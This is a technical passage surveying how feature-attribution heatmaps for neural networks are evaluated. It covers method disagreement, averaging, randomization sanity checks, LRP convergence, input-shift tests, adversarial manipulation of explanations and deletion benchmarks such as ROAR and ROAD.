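An experiment with census data shows why the third step matters. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then tested six versions of rounding the ages given to the model. One version replaced every age from 44 to 90 with 67. Patel ran KernelSHAP and LIME several times on the same 120 people and compared how much rounding changed the score for age with how much that score varied between runs on unrounded ages. Rounding had the larger effect in all six versions for KernelSHAP, but in only two for LIME. Someone who ran LIME only once could have mistaken random variation for an effect of rounding.

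The choice of measure mattered here too. Rounding changed the inputs' scores but hardly changed their ranking (median rank correlations were above 0.979), so a study that compared only rankings would have missed the changes.

Two methods can pass the first three steps and still disagree. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values disagree on the small network because they divide the interaction differently. This would count as a substantive disagreement under the protocol, but neither method is necessarily wrong.

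Sarpong and Commey also state a stricter principle, that disagreement between methods is informative only if they share a path and a distribution of altered inputs. Integrated gradients and Shapley values fail this test, because integrated gradients changes all the inputs together, while Shapley values change them one at a time. If two methods matched on every such choice, any remaining disagreement could come from little besides approximation error and the way the network is built.

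### Does agreement show that the methods are right?

Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if they could have made different mistakes. LRP-0 and gradient × input, for example, are mathematically equivalent on ReLU networks without biases, so their agreement there isn't strong evidence. In an experiment with watermarked images, several methods made the same error.

The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed closely on Krishna and colleagues' tabular data, but neither measures contribution. In the geoscience benchmark, their correlations with the true contributions were only 0.03 and 0.07. Koenen and Wright trained a network on data in which three inputs added their own values to the output. Both methods gave each of these inputs a score of about 1, whatever its value. This is the correct sensitivity, but a reader who mistook it for the contribution would not discover the error by comparing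 the two methods.

Developers can also train a model so that different methods' explanations of it agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this, with a setting that controls how much they agree. The explanations may well be correct, for example if training has made the model more nearly linear. But because the training objective produced the agreement, the agreement isn't independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

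### Does averaging several methods help?

Averaging reduces errors that differ between methods. Let t be an input's true score, e_m the score from method m, and ē the average over the methods. Then

(ē − t)² = average of (e_m − t)² − average of (e_m − ē)²

The last term is never negative, so the squared error of the average is at most the methods' typical squared error. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) uses this result to justify averaging heatmaps. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) applies the same idea to images altered to produce misleading heatmaps.

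If the true score is 2 and two methods give 1 and 4, their squared errors are 1 and 4. The average of the two scores is 2.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. If the methods give 3 and 4 instead, their squared errors are still 1 and 4, but the average score has a squared error of 2.25. This is below the two methods' mean squared error of 2.5 but worse than the better method alone, because both scores are too high.

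The argument also assumes that all the methods estimate the same quantity, and the result depends on which methods are included. For the small network at (2, 1), averaging integrated gradients with the Shapley values gives (3, 0). Adding LRP-0, gradient × input and DeepLIFT changes the average to (3.6, −0.6), even though these three give the same scores as integrated gradients.

Weighted averages don't remove this problem. *MESD* (2026), which measures whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people, rescales SHAP and LIME scores and combines them with user-chosen weights. In Patel's experiment, SHAP scores were shares of a probability and LIME scores were slopes, so rescaling would give them the same total size but they would still measure different things. *WISCA* (2025) combines methods for tabular data and accounts for the model's confidence in each prediction, but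 a confident prediction can still have a wrong explanation.

Combinations of attribution methods give the best results when their weights are chosen by a test. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) optimises the weights for robustness or faithfulness, and its combinations consistently outperformed the individual methods in its experiments. This is good evidence that a combination can improve a chosen measure, but weaker evidence that the combined heatmap is closer to the truth, because measures of faithfulness conflict with one another.

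Retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse how a single method ranks correlated inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the method's results over several retrained models makes the ranking stable, but inputs with interchangeable roles end up tied.

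## Do the heatmaps change when the network changes?

Several methods can agree on a heatmap and share the same error, so each method also needs its own test. One way to test a method is to change the network. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned parameters, and stay the same after a change that doesn't affect the network's behaviour. Popular methods fail both kinds of test, though researchers disagree about how much some of the failures matter.

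### Random parameters and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). "Saliency map" is another name for a heatmap. They replaced the parameters of a trained network's top layer with random numbers and recomputed the heatmap, then did the same with each layer below in turn until the whole network was random. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs. They also randomized single layers while keeping the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

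In another test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its heatmaps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps can't show what distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps by the rank correlation of their scores, with and without signs. They also measured whether the heatmaps' edges run in the same directions, and used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.

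| Method | Heatmap after randomizing parameters | Heatmap after shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Does not change | Changes, but still covers most of the digit |

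A software error exaggerated the result for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues reported that its heatmaps stayed the same even when every layer was random. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in that code kept the heatmaps identical for the early layers. In their own tests, the heatmaps still did not change when only the last layer was random. Guided backpropagation therefore still fails, since the last layer determines which class the network predicts.

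Guided backpropagation's heatmaps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all. Edges often lie on the object, so a person may accept a drawing of edges as an explanation, even though a random network can produce one. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3 by 3 convolutional filter and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the surrounding neurons are active. In a uniform area these neurons are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near edges.

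Gradient × input keeps the object visible because it multiplies the gradient by the image. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and randomizing the network changes the gradient from (3, −2, 4, −1) to (−1, 5, −2, 3). The scores change from (0, 0, 4, −1) to (0, 0, −2, 3). The black pixels score zero both times, so the bright shape remains although the gradient is now meaningless. On Inception v3, the rank correlation between the original and randomized heatmaps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when the scores kept their signs, but it stayed high when the signs were ignored.

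Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, remove this leftover structure by comparing each pixel's scores across classes. They compute gradient × input for every class and keep a pixel's score for the chosen class only if it is positive and no other class has a higher one, or negative and no other class has a lower one. In a random network with 1,000 classes, the chosen class has the highest score at about one pixel in 1,000 and the lowest at about as many, so the heatmap is almost blank. In a trained network, the predicted class has a much higher logit than the others and keeps more of its pixels. The method passes the test, but it only filters the finished gradient × input scores, so the scores that remain have the same weaknesses.

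### Why the z+ rule ignores the upper layers

Sixt and colleagues ran the test on more propagation methods and found that most failed, including deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution and LRP-αβ with its usual settings. They proved why the z+ rule fails. The rule passes relevance from one layer to the next by multiplying it by a matrix of non-negative shares, so a heatmap comes from multiplying many of these matrices.

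Take two layers of two neurons each, with the matrix

A = [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]]

In the first column, the first upper neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second. In the second column, the second upper neuron passes 40% to the first lower neuron and 60% to the second. If every layer has this matrix, the shares after several layers are as follows.

| Layers | Shares of the first upper neuron | Shares of the second upper neuron | Gap |
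|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |

After ten layers the gap is about 0.000006, and both neurons divide their relevance in the proportions 0.571 to 0.429, so it makes no visible difference which neuron started with the relevance. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another has rank 1 and maps every vector to a multiple of the same vector. The layers above can therefore only rescale the heatmap, or flip all its signs if the randomized output is negative. Rescaling the heatmap for display then removes the change in scale.

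In a real network the matrices differ from layer to layer and depend on the activations, so heatmaps still differ between images. The theorem covers an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit, and it excludes limits with a zero column or with two columns with no overlap. It therefore doesn't establish how much convergence occurs in a network with 16 or 50 layers, so Sixt and colleagues had to measure it.

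They used 200 ImageNet photographs with the networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. At an upper layer, they replaced the relevance with two unrelated random vectors, passed both down to the first layer and compared the directions of the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. All the methods reached at least 0.99 except LRP-0, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, LRP-αβ with the unusually high setting α = 5. Even in a network with only six layers, the median similarity for the z+ rule was above 0.999999.

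The same problem appears without randomizing the network. Sixt and colleagues compared the heatmap for the correct class with one for a class chosen at random. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, the z+ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 had an L1 difference of 0.000371 after rescaling, so a user asking about either class would see almost the same heatmap.

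Negative shares can prevent convergence. If the columns of the matrix are (1.4, −0.4) and (−0.6, 1.6), relevance is still conserved, but the gap grows from 2 to 4 to 8 over three layers. LRP-0 allows such shares and does not converge, though the same growth can also amplify small differences into noise. DeepLIFT does not converge because a negative weight turns a positive score into a negative one and the reverse. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing of positive and negative scores, DeepLIFT converged too. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 has some negative shares but still converged on both networks.

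### How far composites help

Composites, which use different LRP rules at different depths, restore some sensitivity to the class. Sixt and colleagues tested LRP-0 in the fully connected layers with LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers below. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, the heatmaps changed when the upper layers were random, but mostly in how strongly each area of the image lit up. The details within each area stayed the same, because convergence began as soon as the relevance reached the convolutional layers.

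The composite did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network has a single fully connected layer, and the pooling layer below it sends the same vector to every position of a 7 by 7 grid. A few 3 by 3 convolutions can mix information across a grid that small, so the relevance converges over the whole image.

Two other remedies compare classes. Contrastive LRP subtracts the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the chosen one, but the two are nearly identical, so only a tiny difference remains. Contrastive excitation backpropagation introduces negative shares in the last layer, which makes the heatmap more sensitive to the class, but Sixt and colleagues expect this effect to vanish in networks with more fully connected layers.

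They also suggest why the problem went unnoticed for years. Most pictures in the common image datasets show one object, so a heatmap that highlights the object looks right whichever class the user selects. This may do little harm in some uses, such as brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, where local patterns are predictive and little in the image points to a competing diagnosis.

### Can a good heatmap fail the test?

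Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a heatmap should depend on the parameters but reject the use of the test to rank methods. The group includes several of the original developers of LRP. They point out that a method that returned fresh random noise every time would get one of the best possible scores. One factor in the SSIM formula is

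(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, a covariance of 0.5 gives a factor of about 0.5, while unrelated noise has a covariance of zero and gives a factor close to zero. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they can score well for the wrong reason.

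Randomizing from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain lake surface, no change in the upper layers can make that patch affect the output, so a heatmap is right to leave it blank both before and after. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry activations past the randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the new logits correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should have changed little.

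Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose one group of neurons has activations at least five times as large as those of another group of the same size. Binder and colleagues proved that the weaker group then has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. The image regions that activate the lower layers most strongly will therefore usually dominate the heatmap, whatever the upper layers do.

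Measurements on removal methods support the point that some similarity is normal. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomized only the last layer of a network and reported the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after. It was 0.49 for removing one input at a time, 0.30 for the gradient and for integrated gradients, and 0.11 for SHAP. Removing one input at a time had the highest correlation of all the methods compared, even though it must depend on the parameters because it uses only the network's output.

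The ranking from the randomization test also conflicts with occlusion tests, which cover the highest-scoring regions and record how far the output falls. Binder and colleagues covered regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a blurred copy of the image and found that guided backpropagation and several LRP rules clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The randomization test ranked these methods in the opposite order. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test can show only whether a heatmap depends on the parameters.

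These objections explain why a good heatmap might keep some of its structure, but they are less convincing for a similarity of nearly 1. They also don't weaken the evidence from the cat and dog heatmaps, which came from an intact network. The occlusion results are compatible with that evidence, because when an image shows a single object, a method can find the region that matters for the predicted class and still return the same region for every other class.

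### Signs and a repaired test

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers process heatmaps before comparing them. If the scores change from (4, −1) to (−4, 1), the evidence reverses but the absolute values stay the same. Binder and colleagues cite a note in which Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs. They also cite studies in which the same method passed or failed depending on the network and the task.

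In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. They kept the signs of the scores and randomized from the bottom layer up, so that trained lower layers could not pass on their old activation patterns. They also avoided scaling each heatmap by its smallest and largest scores, because these vary almost arbitrarily between methods.

One of their two versions averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of noisy methods' advantage. The similarity scores of gradient methods rose strongly, which is a worse result, while those of the z+ rule and guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains part of the original ranking but far from all of it.

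The other version measures how much the heatmap's entropy rises, relative to its original value, when the whole network is randomized. It sorts each heatmap's scores into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, rather than comparing the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. If 90% of the scores are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the scores spread evenly over four bins after randomization, the entropy is 1.39, a rise of about 3.3 times the original value.

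This version placed guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, the opposite of the original finding. No method consistently came first across the four combinations of network and dataset. The researchers included random scores as a control, and these usually ranked lower than in the original test, as they should. But in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below the random scores by small margins.

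Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves, by checking whether small disturbances left the results unchanged and large ones changed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74. One of the two new versions beat the original in all 16 comparisons, though often by less than the uncertainty. Every attribution method they examined gave at least somewhat different heatmaps when the network was randomized. All of them therefore passed if the test is treated as pass-or-fail, but even a tiny change is enough to pass.

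The entropy version also assumes that a random network should produce a more complex heatmap. A method can meet this condition by reproducing the input image, because a full photograph has more varied values than the outline of one object. Experiments from the following year suggest that guided backpropagation and the z+ rule roughly reproduce the input.

### Heatmaps that resemble the input

In a random network, the heatmaps of guided backpropagation, the z+ rule and similar methods come close to the input image. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that this happens because all these methods discard negative terms. A ReLU neuron is active only if its weight vector points roughly in the same direction as the input. The gradient adds up the weight vectors of the active neurons, some with positive signs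 and some with negative, so they partly cancel. Without the negative terms, the sum contains only vectors that point toward the input.

For example, suppose the input is (1, 0) and three active neurons have the weight vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0). If the signals from the layer above are 1, −1 and 1, the gradient is (1, 2), whose cosine similarity with the input is 0.45. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal and returns (2, 1), with a similarity of 0.89. Zheng and colleagues prove that with enough neurons and random weights that favour no direction, the result approaches the input. Drawing new random weights therefore hardly changes the heatmap.

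In deeper networks, the resemblance builds up from layer to layer. On VGG-16, it increased as Zheng and colleagues applied the modified rules to more layers, and it was stronger with random weights than with trained ones. The trained network's heatmaps kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches behind it. Training therefore affects these heatmaps by determining which parts of the image still activate the upper layers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps show what information the network uses and should not be read as importance scores.

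Zheng and colleagues present two experiments as evidence against the earlier explanations. They first set most of the upper layers' weights to zero instead of randomizing them, and the heatmaps lost much of their content. In their view, the rank-1 theory predicts no change. But the theorem excludes matrices with empty or non-overlapping columns, and zeroing most of the weights brings the matrices closer to this excluded case, so the result doesn't refute the theory.

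They then started the backward pass from either the strongest or the weakest 10% of active neurons in a layer. For upper layers, both gave the same heatmap. This counts against large activations as the explanation for the similarity, but convergence to rank 1 also predicts this result for the z+ rule. The main advantage of the alignment account is that it also covers guided backpropagation, which is not a product of non-negative matrices.

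### Comparing the calculations instead of the pictures

As *Playing the Network Backward* showed, randomizing a network can change the routes from the output to the inputs even where the heatmaps look similar. The paper measures this change with the Hellinger distance. If p and q are the probabilities of a route in two networks, the distance is

H = √(1 − Σ √(p·q))

where the sum runs over all routes. It is 0 if every route has the same probability in both networks and 1 if the networks have no routes in common. For two routes with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 in one network and 0.9 and 0.1 in the other, H is 0.32.

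When the upper layers were randomized, the distance jumped at the first randomized layer and then stayed near the value for two completely random networks. The heatmaps changed less. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, LRP-αβ heatmaps for the fully random network still had a rank correlation of 0.45 in absolute value with the originals. For LRP-ε on VGG-16, the correlation was 0.34. Across images, the distance was almost unrelated to how similar the heatmaps were, with correlations of at most 0.19.

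This locates the failure in the last step, where the method adds up the routes at each pixel. The failure still matters, because users see only the heatmap. The distance is also close to its maximum after one layer is randomized, so it can show that two calculations differ but is less useful for measuring how badly a network has degraded.

### Same behaviour, different heatmap

The reverse test makes a change that the network's output does not reflect. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant m to every input and subtracted its effect from the biases of the first layer:

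new bias = old bias − Σ w_i·m_i

Each neuron then receives the same sum as before, so the activations, outputs and gradients do not change. This is like switching a thermometer from Celsius to kelvin and adjusting the formula that uses the reading.

Suppose we subtract 2 from x1 in the small network, so the input (2, 1) becomes (0, 1), and change the biases of the two hidden neurons to 4 and −4 to compensate. The output is still 3 and the gradient is still (2, −1). But gradient × input now gives (0, −1) instead of (4, −1), so x1, which had the highest score, now scores 0. Integrated gradients from zero also changes to (0, −1). If we shift the baseline along with the data, to (−2, 0), integrated gradients gives (4, −1) again.

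Kindermans and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier by changing the range of pixel values from 0 to 1 into −1 to 0.

| Heatmap unchanged | Heatmap changed |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient × input |
| Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients from zero |
| Integrated gradients from a black image | LRP with a root of zero |
| PatternAttribution | |

SmoothGrad gave the same result as the method it averaged. Guided backpropagation passes this test, although it fails the randomization test, because it uses only the weights and activations, which the shift does not change.

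Integrated gradients fails here because the baseline was not chosen for what it represents. After the shift, zero stands for white instead of black, so the method compares the digit with a different image. Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard pattern to all the images and subtracted its effect in the same way. The pattern then appeared in the heatmaps of integrated gradients, even with their black baseline, because they had filled that baseline with the lowest pixel value, which left out the checkerboard. PatternAttribution was unaffected because it estimates its root from how the inputs vary together, which adding a constant doesn't change.

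An attacker can change a heatmap without touching the network at all. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for small changes to an image that would produce a heatmap of their choice. They minimised

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ·‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x′ is the altered image, h its heatmap and g the network's output. The first term pulls the heatmap toward the target, and the second keeps the output the same. The search needs the derivative of the heatmap, which is zero almost everywhere for the gradient of a ReLU network. They therefore ran it on a copy of the network with the smooth activation function softplus and checked the results on the original.

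"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" tested an attack that alters the input image to change its heatmap. It attacked six methods on VGG-16, with 100 images for each: the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and LRP with the deep Taylor rules. An altered photograph of a dog produced the heatmap of a cat, and another image produced a heatmap that spelled out a sentence. The changes to the images were barely visible, the predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. The attack also worked on three other networks. It worked on the z+ rule too, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on the upper layers can still be easy to manipulate through the input.

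Dombrowski and colleagues trace the weakness of the gradient to the curvature of the surface formed by all images for which the network gives the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. Moving 0.01 along the edge of a circle turns the perpendicular by about 0.6 degrees if the radius is 1, but by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.01. In a ReLU network, the surface has creases where the gradient jumps, as it does in the small network at (2, 4/3).

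For networks with softplus, they proved that the gradient's direction changes by at most β·C·d, where d is the distance along the surface, C depends on the weights, and β controls how closely softplus resembles ReLU. A smaller β makes softplus smoother and lowers this limit, so they suggest replacing ReLU with softplus, with β around 1, when computing the heatmap. This largely recovered the original heatmaps, including those of LRP, and took one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needs 10 to 50 passes. Attackers who know about the smoothing can target the smoothed heatmap, but with less success.

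A smoothed heatmap explains a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction, but the manipulated gradient is the network's true gradient at the altered image, correctly calculated. The attack therefore shows how little the gradient at a single point reveals about a prediction that stays the same at the points around it.

Training can reduce the curvature of the network itself, so that the heatmap and the prediction come from the same function. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines softplus activations, a penalty on the second derivatives at the training points, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small and flattens the angles at the creases. In a network trained with all three, the heatmap stayed roughly the same when the input changed slightly.

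## Does removing the highlighted inputs change the output?

A heatmap can depend on all of a network's parameters and still highlight pixels that have no effect on the prediction. Deletion tests measure this effect directly by removing inputs from highest score to lowest and recording the output after each step. A fast drop in the output suggests that the heatmap highlights the inputs the prediction depends on. However, something has to replace each removed input, and the choice of replacement can change which method does best.

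### Deletion and insertion curves

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposed a deletion test for images called region perturbation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe its main experiments, which divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels. The test has four steps:

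1. Rank the squares by their relevance in the heatmap.
2. Replace the pixels of the top square with random values and record the output.
3. Continue with the next square, without restoring the earlier ones, for L steps.
4. Average the drop in output over the whole sequence.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If x_k is the image after k replacements, then

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x_k)], with k from 0 to L

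Suppose the output starts at 10, and removing squares in the order of one heatmap lowers it to 6, 3 and 2. The drops from the starting output are 0, 4, 7 and 8, so their average, the AOPC, is 4.75. If the order of a second heatmap lowers the output to 9, 5 and 2, the AOPC is 3.5. Both orders end at 2, but the first has a higher AOPC because it lowers the output more in the early steps.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko added a second curve in their 2018 paper introducing RISE, a method that scores pixels by the outputs for randomly masked images. For the deletion curve, they set pixels to zero, and a smaller area under the curve is better. For the insertion curve, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels, highest scores first. Here a larger area is better because it means a few pixels are enough to recover the prediction.

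The deletion and insertion curves can lead to different conclusions. In the earlier occlusion example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), deleting either input alone at (1, 1) leaves the output at 1, but inserting either one into (0, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1.

Both curves depend only on the order of the scores. In the small network at (2, 1), LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 gives scores of 6 and −3, and the Shapley values are 2 and 1. Both methods rank x1 first, so their curves are identical. The test therefore can't show whether x2 supported the prediction or counted against it.

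### The choice of replacement

Removing x1 from the small network at (2, 1) can leave the output unchanged, lower it or raise it, depending on the value that replaces x1.

| New value of x1 | h1 | h2 | f | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | −2 |

A tester who replaces x1 with zero would conclude that it is irrelevant, and one who replaces it with 1 would conclude that it supports the prediction. Each conclusion is correct for the replacement value used.

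For images, some replacements remove less information than others. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of covering image segments: six fixed colours, a random colour for each segment, and each segment's own average colour. The average colour hid the least information from the network. A patch of clear sky, for example, looks almost the same when filled with its average blue. The difference grew with more segments per image, because smaller segments have more uniform colours.

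### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion tests is that the output may drop because the altered image is unlike the images the network was trained on, not because the deleted pixels were important.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates the problem by adding random masks to a comparison of attribution methods. It attributes the drop in output to both the loss of the pixels' information and the isolation of pixels from their neighbours. Scattered deletions isolate many more pixels than one compact patch of the same total size, so a method with speckled heatmaps, such as the plain gradient, can gain an advantage over one with smooth heatmaps.

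Samek and colleagues saw a related effect in their review, where they filled the gaps by inpainting, which estimates missing pixels from their surroundings. In their tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the output fell fastest at first with integrated gradients, but then the fall stalled. They connect this with adversarial examples, which they note did not affect occlusion or LRP. A fast initial drop is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the object.

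*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It replaces the pixels that an attribution method scores highest with the average colour in every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a drop in accuracy can't be due to their unfamiliarity. By this test, many popular methods were no better than choosing pixels at random. The exceptions were SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average over noisy copies of the image.

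However, ROAR tests a different network from the one that the heatmaps explain. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by their heads, and a heatmap correctly highlights the heads. Once the heads are removed, the new network can learn to recognise dogs by their bodies and stay accurate. Under ROAR, this would count as a failure of the heatmap. The test is also slow, since it requires training a new network for every combination of method and share of pixels removed.

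Another flaw in ROAR is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, a problem Rong, Leemann and colleagues analysed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). If a method highlights exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7, removing them leaves a blank area in the shape of a 7. The new network can learn to recognise that shape, so its accuracy stays high and a precise heatmap scores poorly.

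Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed area harder to recognise. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. If two missing pixels a and b lie in a row between pixels with values of 2 and 8, for example, the conditions are

a = (2 + b)/2

b = (a + 8)/2

The solution is a = 4 and b = 6, which gives a smooth transition without a visible edge. ROAD also tests the original network instead of retraining it, which cut computation by up to 99%. The original objection still partly applies, though, because filling a large area this way produces a blur that the network may not have seen in training.

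*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) examined 40 strategies for replacing removed pixels, from average colours to inpainting with diffusion models. Different strategies produced contradictory rankings of the attribution methods. The paper also measured how far each strategy takes images outside the range that the network can handle, and found that strategies with similar values gave consistent rankings.

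They also proposed a measure that depends less on the replacement strategy. It runs the deletion test twice, removing the highest scores first in one run and the lowest first in the other, and subtracts the area under the first curve from the area under the second. Suppose the output averages 0.3 in the first run and 0.7 in the second, a difference of 0.4. If a cruder replacement lowers both averages by 0.1, the difference is still 0.4. The subtraction removes only damage that is the same in both runs, so it does not help if scattered deletions in one run do more damage than compact ones in the other.

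In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) chose replacements by experiment for models that read scanned documents. They replaced a random 10% to 80% of the inputs and kept the replacement that reduced the model's performance least. They reason that every replacement removes the information, so any extra loss probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. But the experiment with average colours suggests that the replacement that reduces performance least may instead leave some of the information in place.

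### Two comparisons from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* tested attribution methods on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. A grid search tried 2,021 settings in total on one photograph per class, and the final test used 565 other photographs. For each method with adjustable settings, the table shows the result for the settings that located objects best in the search, so some methods could do better at deletion with other settings. Pixel flipping is the area under the output curve for the first 20% of deletions, and selectivity is a related deletion measure. Lower is better for both, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

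| Method | Pixel flipping | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers | 6.43 (6.23–6.62) | 4.58 (4.45–4.71) |
| LRP-γ | 6.64 (6.44–6.83) | 4.45 (4.32–4.57) |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 6.97 (6.78–7.15) | 4.85 (4.73–4.97) |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 (6.83–7.20) | 5.03 (4.89–5.16) |
| Adapted αβ rule | 7.48 (7.31–7.64) | 5.11 (4.99–5.23) |
| KernelSHAP | 7.50 (7.35–7.65) | 5.14 (5.01–5.26) |
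| Gradient | 8.08 (7.94–8.22) | 6.03 (5.91–6.15) |

The LRP rules did best, but which one came first depended on the measure. The intervals for AttnLRP and LRP-γ overlap, but comparing the two on the same images shows a significant difference on both measures, in opposite directions. The adapted αβ rule, which was the best in this comparison at locating objects, did worse at deletion than ordinary LRP-αβ. Choosing its settings for faithfulness instead improved its pixel-flipping result to 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP's.

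The best-performing LRP rule also depends on the network. In pixel-flipping tests, LRP-ε did best on VGG-16 and LRP-γ did best on ResNet-50. These results support LRP as a family of methods, but not any single rule for all networks.

In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) compared 15 methods, not including LRP, on nine measures. They used ResNet-50 and a transformer, PVT-v2-B2, on photographs from ImageNet, a pet-breed dataset and a flower dataset. Five of the measures concern faithfulness, and the table shows three of them, averaged over the six combinations of network and dataset. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and correlates each set's total score with the resulting drop in output.

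| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.006 |
| Gradient with signs | 0.254 | 0.244 | −0.008 |
| Gradient × input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.067 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 |
| Expected gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 |
| Integrated gradients, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 |
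| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 |

Averaging integrated gradients over 16 images of random noise ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. Changing only the baseline, from a black image to a single noise image, more than halved the area under the deletion curve. The choice of baseline therefore mattered more here than many differences between methods.

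Part of this advantage may come from the test, in which Kavak and Wachinger replaced deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images. The noise in their method averages out to mid-grey, which is probably much closer to that colour than black is, so the method and the test measure more similar things. But the method also came first or second on all three measures of how well it located objects, which involve no replacement, so the test can't explain the whole advantage.

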